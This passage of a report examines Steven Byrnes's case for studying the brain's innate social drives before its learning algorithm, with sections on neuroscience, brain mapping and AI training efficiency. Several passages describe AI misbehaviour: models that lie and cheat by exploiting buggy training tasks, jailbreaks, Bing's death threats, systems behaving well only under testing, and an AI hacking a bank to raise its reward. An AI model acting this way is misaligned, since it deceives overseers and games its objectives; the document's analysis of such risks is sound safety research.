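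Byrnes rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving family would be enough. A person without social drives who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream might learn that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds people joining it. This gives them no wish to behave as Ahmed does, and they'll join only if they want ice cream. Similarly, an AI without social drives could learn everything its family knows about kindness and use it only to get what it wants. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy and ended up making them better at faking it.

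Upbringing would still matter for a system with social drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers how people come to take pride in some qualities and not others. Someone might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children are, or because they love the films and see that love as part of who they are. Byrnes thinks people who care about finding the truth often came to do so through love of a subject, and hopes a brain-like AI could do the same. But as the example shows, two systems with identical drives might end up valuing quite different things.

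### Why Byrnes expects language models to be easier

*Foom & Doom 2* argues that brain-like AI would be harder to align than today's language models, meaning harder to give motives its designers would want. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence, so most of them aren't planning for a brain-like system at all.

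Byrnes's main reason is that a language model gets both its skills and its humanlike manners from learning to predict human writing and then producing what it has learned to predict. In a rough example, he supposes that an untrained network would correctly answer a hard mathematical problem with a probability of 10^-50. Learning from text raises the probability to 0.1%, a factor of 10^47, and all further training raises it to 30%, a factor of 300. Further training mostly picks out behaviour the model had already learned from text, and a good deal of the behaviour in human writing is decent.

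A brain-like system would get its skills from reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the learner a score and the learner comes to want whatever raises it. Observing people would teach it facts about them without making it resemble them. Byrnes expects such a system to treat people as one more complicated mechanism to exploit unless its reward function, the code that sets the score, makes kindness rewarding in itself, and nobody knows how to write such a function.

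Byrnes thinks that training a second model to recognise good behaviour and using its judgements as the reward would fail, because a model that sees only behaviour can't distinguish a system that does nothing wrong from one that doesn't get caught. A brain-like system would also keep learning after its release, so it could be well-meaning when its developers tested it and change later. This continued learning would also make it difficult for a weaker AI to supervise the system. If the system had spent six months building a company, the supervisor would have to learn nearly everything the system had learned in order to judge a single decision.

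Greenblatt, who also doubted Byrnes's account of a sudden jump, thinks many existing safety methods would carry over to brain-like AI, including training on human feedback, studying a model's internal workings, and restricting what an untrusted system can do. Greenblatt also expects developers to combine language models with the new method, in which case some habits learned from human writing might survive, so Byrnes's argument applies most strongly to a system that learns from scratch.

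### The only working example

The best argument for giving AI human-like motives is that people are the only general intelligences we know of that often care about others, even when they gain nothing by it. A designer could start with motives that already work, however imperfectly, in billions of people, instead of inventing a set of goals and hoping it is complete. Byrnes suspects that the part to copy is fairly small. He guesses that the genetic instructions for compassion and following norms amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and he thinks AI designers could write such drives directly instead of finding them by chance, as evolution did. This is partly why he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

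But psychopaths have human brains too. If Byrnes is right that they learn much as other people do and differ in their innate drives, then copying the learning parts of the brain would not give an AI human kindness. Publishing the learning algorithm before anyone understood the drives would let developers copy what makes people capable without what makes most of them safe to live with. The human example therefore supports research on the drives and gives no reason to hurry research on the learning algorithm.

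Human kindness also developed among people of roughly equal power, and a machine might be in a very different position. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the concern that even a faithful copy of a person would be both extremely powerful and cut off from humanity. Social drives might not last, either. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* compared some moral rules to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels that disgust might still happily build a robot to pick them up, and an AI that disliked killing could similarly build a successor that didn't mind it. Byrnes replied that people feel responsible for what they build, and that someone who makes a robot to murder you is still a bad friend, but he wasn't sure how well this feeling would hold up in a machine.

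### The record of language models

Researchers can test language models, with mixed results, but nobody has a brain-like general AI to test. In *Foom & Doom 2*, written in mid-2025, Byrnes accepted that models such as Anthropic's Claude generally seemed nice, and thought it implausible that this was a front for scheming. But language models don't always carry good behaviour into new situations as a person would. Byrnes's examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and the death threats that Bing's chatbot once made.

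Newer training methods may have made models less trustworthy. They reward a model for succeeding at tasks whose results a program can check, and Byrnes cites heavy users who found that models trained this way lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted that some of the early training tasks had bugs that let a model succeed by cheating. Byrnes expects developers to fix the bugs, but doesn't know whether this kind of training can ever make a model more capable without making it at least slightly less trustworthy. The users' impressions are weak evidence, but they fit Byrnes's view that models' good behaviour comes mainly from imitating people. A brain-like system that started from nothing would not begin with that behaviour.

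If companies struggle to keep a system honest when it begins by imitating people, they will probably find it harder with one that doesn't. On present evidence, language models look easier to align than brain-like AI, though the problem of aligning them is far from solved. That counts against the idea that slowing brain-like AI would block a safer route.

Byrnes doesn't think staying with language models is the answer. He expects developers who want superintelligence from them to rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation, which would remove the main reason for their good behaviour. And if language models became capable enough to do AI research by themselves, he thinks they would invent brain-like AI, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people.

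## Brain anatomy and the case for studying innate drives first

Byrnes wants the designers of any future brain-like general AI to already know how human kindness works. He therefore proposes that neuroscientists work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially the circuits behind social instincts, and the cortex later, ideally much later.

Research is currently going in the opposite order. Byrnes thinks that almost all of the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, and few of them ask how the brain calculates the reward. AI research has a similar gap. In *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what to reward, and that the rest is about how to get more reward.

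### How an innate drive gets attached to a learned idea

Adam Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, illustrates the problem in Asterisk. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed. The shame comes largely from the steering parts of the brain, which have no concept of a scientist. That concept forms in the cortex through experience, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. This raises the question of how the concept comes to trigger shame.

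Part of Byrnes's answer is that the steering parts of the brain process sensory input themselves. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, responds to a few coarse visual patterns. Genes fix its wiring, so evolution could connect those patterns directly to reactions such as flinching. The visual cortex learns to recognise far more, but what its neurons represent isn't fixed in advance.

The other part is a set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors and places mainly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns to predict a particular steering signal, such as a flinch or goosebumps. In a simplified version, a predictor gives each cortical neuron a weight *w*, and after each event the weight changes by

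η × (F − P) × x,

where x is the neuron's activity, F is 1 if the steering signal occurred and 0 if it didn't, P is what the predictor expected, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose that η is 0.5 and that one neuron becomes active whenever a child hears the word "spider". If the child hears the word on three occasions when a real spider makes them flinch, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. By then the word alone produces a strong prediction, and the steering parts can react to a strong prediction much as they would to the spider.

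### From a crude face detector to concern for a friend

Newborns prefer to look at faces and at head-like shapes with two eye spots above a mouth, according to Parenting Science's *The Social World of Newborns*. They don't seem to have learned this preference. The MIT Press Reader's *Born Knowing* reports that seeing real faces, if it has any effect, weakens it.

In *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (last revised May 2026), Byrnes suggests how such a crude detector might lead to caring about people. When a face-like pattern appears, the baby's brainstem turns the eyes and attention towards it. It also switches on an internal signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about another person". Meanwhile, the cortex learns what the baby's mother looks and sounds like, and a predictor learns which of these cortical patterns go along with the signal. Eventually her voice from the next room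 is enough to switch the signal on, and years later a text message from a friend can do the same.

The child also has predictors for its own feelings. When it is in pain, the cortex represents the pain, and a predictor learns to link that representation to the body's distress. Byrnes proposes that the "another person" signal makes the brain ignore its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be one it associates with the other person. If the signal is on and the predictor indicates distress, the steering parts can treat this as evidence that someone else is suffering, even without information about who it is or why.

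In the last step, this evidence produces a motive. Byrnes suggests that the steering parts keep a running measure of whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. A friend's distress feels bad and a friend's pleasure feels good, so the child learns to do things that help friends. For an enemy the feelings are reversed, and the same circuit produces spite. An engineer who copied the circuit into an AI would have to decide what to do about the spite.

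Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the brief gap in attention to one's own body, and much less confident about the final circuit, which he calls speculative and at best oversimplified. He can't say exactly where the "another person" signal would be. Researchers could look for it by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its outputs, which requires a detailed wiring map.

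### Evidence for the division

All of this assumes that the brain divides into parts that learn almost everything and parts that mostly don't. One reason to think so is that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, although different areas handle sight, language and planning. In *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain*, Byrnes argues that similar tissue could learn such different jobs from different inputs, just as one type of neural network can learn to produce text or images. He also notes that six-layered cortex changes gradually into three-layered cortex. That makes sense if both run versions of one algorithm, because a halfway form between two unrelated algorithms would rarely work. The uniformity is only approximate, though. One study distinguished 180 areas of the human cortex, which differ in their connections and the thickness of their layers.

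Byrnes's other anatomical argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so genes can hardly specify each connection. Fruit flies with identical genes differ in the equivalent wiring. If the mixing is partly random, the neurons that receive its output must learn how to use it.

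Surveys of cell types add a different kind of evidence. An atlas of the mouse brain published in December 2023 covers 32 million cells and contains more than 5,300 cell types (Siegel 2023, *Scientists Unveil First Complete Cellular Map of Adult Mouse Brain*). Hongkui Zeng, one of the researchers, said they had assumed that the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex, but found that its organisation and cell types were very different (The Scientist, *A Cell by Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*). A first atlas of the human brain, also from 2023, showed unexpectedly high variety in the midbrain and hindbrain too.

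*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the number of neurons in each mouse brain region with the number of cell types there. It describes the relationship as a power law, in which a region with N neurons has a number of types proportional to N^b. In the learning parts of the brain, such as the cortex, b is well below 1, and in the steering parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, it is above 1. To illustrate with invented values, if b is 0.2, a region with ten times the neurons has about 1.6 times as many types; if b is 1.2, it has about 16 times as many. Evolution seems to have enlarged the cortex mostly by making more copies of the same units, while it kept adding new kinds of cell to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

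Cell types matter here because they make it possible to wire a circuit without learning. In Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI Is Missing Something Fundamental About the Brain* (2025), Marblestone explains that if two particular neurons have to connect from birth, they probably need distinctive molecules to recognise each other. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the brainstem monitors breathing, and an animal can't safely learn that by trial and error.

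Chen and Macosko's interpretation draws on Byrnes's ideas. They credit him with inspiring the division into two subsystems and thank him for helping with the writing. The cell counts, which are independent of him, suggest that genes specify a great deal below the cortex. They don't suggest that the cortex starts out with no useful content, because genes might build an innate module from ordinary cortical cells by controlling how they connect. The thalamus also doesn't fit neatly into the two-subsystem division. Chen and Macosko list it among the regions with the greatest variety of cell types, while Byrnes thinks one of its main jobs is to help run the cortex's learning algorithm.

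There is also direct evidence that the steering parts produce motives. *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* notes that some small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control aggression and others control parenting. Chen and Macosko cite rare human cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. A stimulated region may only pass a signal along, so these cases don't prove that the feelings originate there.

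### Evidence against it

If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must produce whatever useful behaviour a newborn shows. Some developmental researchers think this is the case, but newborns' cortex is already active. *Infant Cortex Responds to Other Humans From Shortly After Birth* describes an experiment in which babies one to five days old watched videos of people and machines. Part of their temporal cortex responded to a moving face but not to a moving arm. This specialisation could be innate, or it could be learned very quickly, since the response was related to the babies' age in hours. In either case, the cortex's response to faces isn't necessarily what makes a baby turn towards them.

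Experiments on newborns are also hard to interpret for other reasons. Scientists have argued for decades about whether newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults or do it in response to anything interesting, including flashing lights. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds and has had plenty of time to learn. Some learning may even happen in the womb. Brain development has no clear moment when construction stops and learning begins, because neurons are still forming and losing connections when the first signals arrive.

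The steering parts also change with experience. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a change in the hypothalamus, and rats that often run short of salt develop a stronger appetite for it. Byrnes thinks these changes are more like updating a counter in a computer program than training a network, since each adjusts one or a few numbers while the cortex adjusts an enormous number. He admits there could be cases in between, but says every example he has looked at fell clearly on one side or the other.

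Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on any of this, and Byrnes says that most have probably never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. Some think evolution "pretrained" the cortex, so it can produce useful behaviour from the start. Byrnes is confident mostly because he has spent years assuming that the cortex learns from scratch and has been able to explain many facts on that assumption. Other people would find this hard to check, and a flexible enough theory can explain almost anything.

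The policy could still make sense if the division is messier than Byrnes thinks. A few innate modules in the cortex would make little difference if most of what a designer needs to know about human motives is elsewhere. But if an important part of human kindness were built into the cortex, researchers could map the hypothalamus completely and still miss it.

### Why Byrnes favours connectomics

Byrnes supports connectomics even though he wants research on the cortex to slow down, because he thinks a wiring map would reveal more about the hypothalamus and brainstem. The connections in an adult's cortex are largely the result of learning, like the weights of a trained model, and give only indirect clues about the algorithm that produced them. Researchers also have probably hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex already, so another map would add little. In the hypothalamus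 and brainstem, the connections largely are the innate program. These regions contain hundreds of separate circuits, and few researchers have bothered to trace them, except for some circuits with obvious medical uses, such as the hunger circuits relevant to obesity.

Others have hoped to learn about algorithms from cortical wiring. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded the best-known map of mouse cortex through its Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme. Even where learning has shaped the connections, a map shows which types of cell connect to which, and genes determine much of that. So the benefit Byrnes expects depends on which brain regions researchers map first. A funder who agreed with him could pay to map the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex.

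Such maps are still small and expensive. Researchers have mapped all the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. The MICrONS map covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and the whole brain is around 500 times larger. Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain with established methods have run to billions of dollars, much of it to pay people to correct the software's mistakes. Two groups that Byrnes follows, E11 Bio and Eon, hope to cut the cost with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show details that would otherwise require an electron microscope. After talking to someone in the field, Byrnes thought that if everything went well, whole primate brains could be mapped by the end of the 2020s, now about three years away, and whole human brains in the 2030s.

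Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so maps of animal brains may not be enough. Mapping only the human hypothalamus would be a much smaller job than mapping a whole human brain. But neurons there also communicate through small proteins called neuropeptides, which can affect cells that aren't directly connected to the neuron releasing them. Researchers would need to know which cells release and detect neuropeptides, and would then need experiments to learn what each circuit does.

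### Marblestone's argument about training signals

Marblestone also wants neuroscientists to study the steering parts, but his argument starts with AI, which he thinks still lacks good training signals to define what a system should get better at. Neuroscience has helped AI before. DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games replayed past experiences, roughly as the hippocampus does, and learned from errors in predicting reward, as some dopamine neurons seem to. By about 2020, many researchers had concluded that simple methods with enormous amounts of computation worked better than ideas borrowed from the brain. Marblestone objects that these methods still rely on very simple training signals, such as how well a model predicts the next word.

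He argues that evolution couldn't rely on anything so simple. An animal rewarded only for surviving or reproducing would usually die before it learned much. Brains therefore reward many intermediate steps, such as play and exploration, and may switch on different signals at different ages. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate signals to different compartments of its learning centre.

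A 2012 computer model that Marblestone cites shows how one simple signal can lead to the next. It starts with an innate detector for one thing making another move, and has no built-in concept of hands or gaze. Hands often do the moving, so the model learns to recognise them. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so it can then learn to tell where someone is looking, which would help a child learn by imitation.

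This makes the general idea more plausible but doesn't confirm Byrnes's account of compassion, which Marblestone relies on heavily. Marblestone acknowledges that the account is not fully worked out, and that testing it without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He expects it to take brain-mapping megaprojects, new research groups and probably more than a few years. Even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not show anyone how to steer a superintelligence.

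### Could the cortex come first anyway?

Byrnes thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex repeats one design, while the other two contain hundreds of unrelated circuits. But designers who want an AI to have compassion don't need to understand the whole hypothalamus, because they can ignore the circuits for things like goosebumps and vomiting.

The simple model from earlier gives a sense of what funders might achieve. Let c be the yearly chance that someone finds the learning algorithm, and k the yearly chance that someone works out the social drives. If both are constant and independent, the probability that someone works out the drives first is k / (k + c). The illustrative figures below keep the earlier value of 0.05 for c and assume that k starts at 0.02.

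| Policy | c | k | Chance that drives come first | Average wait for the learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 20 years |
| Restraint on the learning parts (the earlier middle case) | 0.0425 | 0.02 | 32% | 23.5 years |
| Enough extra work on drives to double k | 0.05 | 0.04 | 44% | 20 years |
| The same extra work, if it also helps build capable AI | 0.06 | 0.04 | 40% | 16.7 years |

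On these numbers, extra work on the drives improves the odds of understanding them first much more than restraint does. This is partly because so few people study the drives now that doubling the effort might take few additional researchers. But doubling the effort might not double k if the real obstacle is the lack of a map. And even if the drives were understood first, a lead of only a month would leave little time to use that knowledge.

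### Could better reward functions make AI more capable?

Marblestone takes seriously the possibility in the last row of the table. He told Patel that he didn't know how the brain learns so much from so little data, but his hunch was that researchers had neglected its many specific training signals. If he is right, studying the steering parts could lead to the sample efficiency that the policy is supposed to delay.

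In *Two Subsystems*, Byrnes replies that intelligence requires only some innate drives. Besides curiosity, he suggests a drive to pay attention to people and language, and thinks a system may need both only early in training. He puts the social instincts in a separate group because high-functioning sociopaths lack the usual ones and can still be highly intelligent. He also stresses the size of the learning parts. The cortex and striatum, roughly speaking, make up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's.

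The two groups overlap, though. The newborn's face detector is the first step in Byrnes's account of compassion, and it also directs babies' attention to the people they can learn most from. Marblestone leans towards the view that human evolution depended on new social instincts that made better use of an existing cortex, for instance by encouraging the young to learn from their elders. Byrnes thinks discoveries about this kind of attention would give AI developers little they don't already have, since a program that detects human speech is trivial to build.

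It is also uncertain how much reward functions contribute to human efficiency. Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts about 15 years and $5 billion. A commenter on *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* replied that new drivers have years of experience of the world, and that people designed roads and cars for human drivers. The commenter thought reward functions affect sample efficiency but aren't the main reason for this gap.

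In the table, the extra research still improves the order of discovery when it helps capability somewhat, but it shortens the average wait by more than three years. The improvement would disappear only if c doubled along with k, and the average wait would then be ten years. Funders could reduce the risk by concentrating on circuits for compassion, guilt and fairness rather than those for curiosity and attention. The two kinds of circuit would be harder to separate in a study of how babies respond to faces.

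### Would anyone build the drives in?

Even if researchers learn how compassion works in the brain, developers may not build it into AI. Byrnes expects them to combine a brain-like learning algorithm with whatever drives make it work, and then reward it for doing what they want. Someone who wants an AI to make money, for example, will probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. He thinks this would work well until the system became clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. Until then, developers would have little reason to replace the simple reward with a complicated set of social drives.

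Some researchers who study the cortex don't consider motives part of their work. Jeff Hawkins, who divides the brain in much the same way as Byrnes, argues that a cortex alone has no goals, so copying it is not dangerous. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Any useful system will also need something that supplies its goals, and its safety will depend on what that something is.

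Studying innate drives first would give careful developers results they could use, and would make it easier for a government or a customer to require their use. Without those results, even a company that wanted to build a compassionate AI would have to guess how to do it. But a careless company could still ignore them, and every developer able to train a brain-inspired AI would have to decide separately whether to use them.

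## Measurements of how efficiently people and machines learn

The effect of a discovery about the brain would depend on how much less efficiently today's AI learns than people do, and on how quickly ordinary AI research is closing that gap. Today's AI learns from enormously more words than a person does. It may also use enormously more computation, which is what chip controls limit, or it may use no more than a person.

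### Words, pictures and ancestors

A person who hears 20,000 words a day hears 7.3 million a year and about 146 million by age 20. Reading for an hour a day from age eight, at 250 words a minute, adds another 66 million, for a total of roughly 200 million.

Large language models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The largest train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. A model trained on 10 trillion words therefore gets 50,000 times as many words as the person, and one trained on 100 trillion tokens gets about 375,000 times as many.

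Flapping Airplanes, a start-up, claims that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than today's AI. The ratio falls in exactly that range if a model trains on 10 trillion to 100 trillion words and a person has heard about 100 million by the age of 14. The claim is reasonable as a ratio of words, but sample efficiency compares how much data two learners need to reach the same skill, and people and models end up with different skills. A model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry. No 20-year-old can do all that, so some of the model's extra words went toward teaching it things the person doesn't know.

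The ratio also depends on what counts as data. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second (a rough guess) and a person is awake for 16 hours a day, their eyes deliver about 8 × 10^14 bytes by the age of 20. Ten trillion words of text take up about 6 × 10^13 bytes, so by this measure the person has had about 14 times as much data as the model. Most visual data is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to talk. Vision probably contributes more to a person's common sense than to their grammar.

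Evolution's contribution to human learning is harder to count. It reaches a baby through a genome of less than a gigabyte, which also has to describe the rest of the body. That is enough room for a very good learning algorithm but not for much knowledge. This weakens the argument that people are inefficient learners because their ancestors did most of the training over hundreds of millions of years. Evolution's work is also more like discovering the algorithm than using it. Someone who found the algorithm would not have to repeat the search, so a discovery would threaten chip controls just as much even if counting evolution makes the human example less impressive.

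Repetition also complicates the comparison. People go over their memories, and the brain seems to replay some experiences during sleep. If a person effectively learns from each sentence ten times, the gap in words processed shrinks tenfold, but the gap in distinct words stays the same.

### Computation over a lifetime

Estimates of how much computation the brain does vary far more than estimates of how many words a person hears. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that modelling the brain's signalling would take 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Over an upbringing of twenty years, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, that comes to about 6.3 × 10^21 to 6.3 × 10^25 operations.

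One of the better-documented AI models is DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. Figures in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) imply that the model's main training run took about 8 × 10^24 operations. The leading American companies don't publish their totals, so the last column below uses a round 10^27 for a very large run.

| Brain's operations per second | Total by age 20 | DeepSeek V4 Pro used | A run of 10^27 would use |
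|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 1,300 times as much | 160,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 13 times as much | 1,600 times as much |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | an eighth as much | 16 times as much |

Byrnes's guess that one gaming GPU might be enough matches the estimates near the top of this table. If the estimates at the bottom are right, a person uses more computation growing up than DeepSeek used to train its model, and even a perfect copy of the brain's learning method would need a training run above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

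In the middle row, the brain performs about 3 × 10^15 operations for every word a person hears or reads. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about 10^12 operations for each token of its training text. The comparison is crude because the brain also has to handle vision, movement and digestion, but people may learn from little data partly because they do thousands of times more computation on each piece of it. Human learning would then resemble hypothetical method B from the start of this report, which needed less data but more computation, so a government with good chip controls would have little to fear from such a method.

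### What machines can learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is the closest thing to a controlled test. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between human and machine language learners. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a harder track. The standard collection contains speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia, but teams may use their own text. The organisers then test the models' grammar and other language skills, including with some tasks they reveal only shortly before the deadline.

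Some small models entered in the first round beat leading large language models of the time on grammar tests. Wilcox (2025) concludes from that round that a model can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles a child's learning. For grammar, the gap of 100,000 mostly disappears, but small models still lack other skills. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is hard to get models of this size to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which large models do easily.

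The winning methods come more from machine learning than from the study of children. In 2023, extra passes over the text helped more than presenting easy material before hard material. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word language-task ranking learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and changes which words it hides as training goes on. Entries that learned from pictures as well as text didn't beat the organisers' baseline models. Entries that learned by interacting with a larger model, a little like a child with a parent, didn't beat the best text-only entries. These two tracks attracted so few teams that the organisers merged them into the main ones for 2026.

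This is only slight evidence against the idea that efficiency will come from cognitive science, because few people tried and their budgets were small. A participant writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* was more positive, and thought that some ideas from how people acquire language had improved learning. In any case, teaching a model in the order young children are taught is very different from knowing how the cortex works.

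The competition also shows how easily computation can substitute for data. In 2024, the organisers found that entries with more computation tended to score higher. Some models had trained on each text hundreds of times, which no child does, so since 2025 the leaderboard has allowed only about ten passes over the training text. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit computation itself, and they doubt that entries use more of it than a child's brain does.

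*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how best to train a model when text is scarce but computation is unlimited. AI companies may soon be in that position, since their computing power is growing faster than the amount of text on the web. The study mostly used 200 million tokens, about 150 million words. Making the model bigger and repeating the text eventually made results worse, because the model memorised the text instead of learning from it. Much stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, prevented this. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. Together, these steps matched the ordinary method with about a fifth of the data. A single smaller model could then learn to imitate the group and keep most of the benefit.

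A factor of five is useful but tiny compared with 100,000, and achieving it takes a lot of computation because every model in the group needs its own training run. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* studies a related approach. A recursive transformer passes text through the same layers several times, which uses more computation per word without adding weights. Because methods like these improve sample efficiency by using more computation, they don't weaken chip controls. Competitions that limit only data aren't designed to find methods that also save computation.

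### How quickly training gets cheaper

Other studies measure computation directly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computation a model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The amount halved about every eight months (with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

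Patel and Han studied where such savings come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 operations, newer text had made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of about 44 over six years, which means the computation needed halved every 13 months. This is near the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues found.

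If most of the gain came from choosing better web pages, neuroscience contributed very little to it, and restraining neuroscience would barely have reduced it. But these models were tiny, and Patel and Han think careful selection matters less for large ones, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think efficiency is the wrong way to judge the model recipes, which mainly let companies use far more computation without the training run breaking down.

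Some improvements also save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, as the transformer did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that the same may be true of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Conversely, Magic, a company that builds coding models, found that many tricks that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. So training efficiency probably improves more slowly for someone with a few GPUs than for a large company.

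Magic's own results show that ordinary improvements can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. In September 2026 it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model (the model before any later training on tasks) with about a fiftieth of the computation. The run cost around $500,000 and used about half as many operations as GPT-3. Magic credits tens of changes to the network's design, the training procedure and the data, rather than a single breakthrough. The saving ranged from about 21 times on mathematics papers to 120 times on computer science papers, which suggests that the choice of data accounts for part of the difference. The comparison measures how well the models predict text, and two models that predict equally well can still differ in what they can do after further training.

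Magic's run used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, so it would be legal even under the 10^24 cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty. The run did not require discovering how the cortex learns.

### The drop in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen, and leading companies rarely release it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that AI companies will use such figures to agree on common safety limits.

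Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower score is better because it means the model typically gives the right token a higher probability. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

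METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

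The data don't establish that algorithmic progress sped up sevenfold. Loss also falls when a company spends more on training, and Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computation each model used. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, so when it fixed the problem, it could use two years of delayed research and a lot of unused computing power at once. This is consistent with Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the loss fell so steeply partly because OpenAI was catching up, and it won't keep falling that fast.

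The exact figure is also uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. The test used a small amount of text, all from one company. In December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the equivalent record for Anthropic. METR found that the loss in that record also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly.

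Loss also leaves out a good deal of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a broad index of capability and o3 scored 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Conversely, two such indices show no sudden change in 2026 matching the drop in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how much they gain from writing out longer reasoning, and that this gain can increase while loss stays the same.

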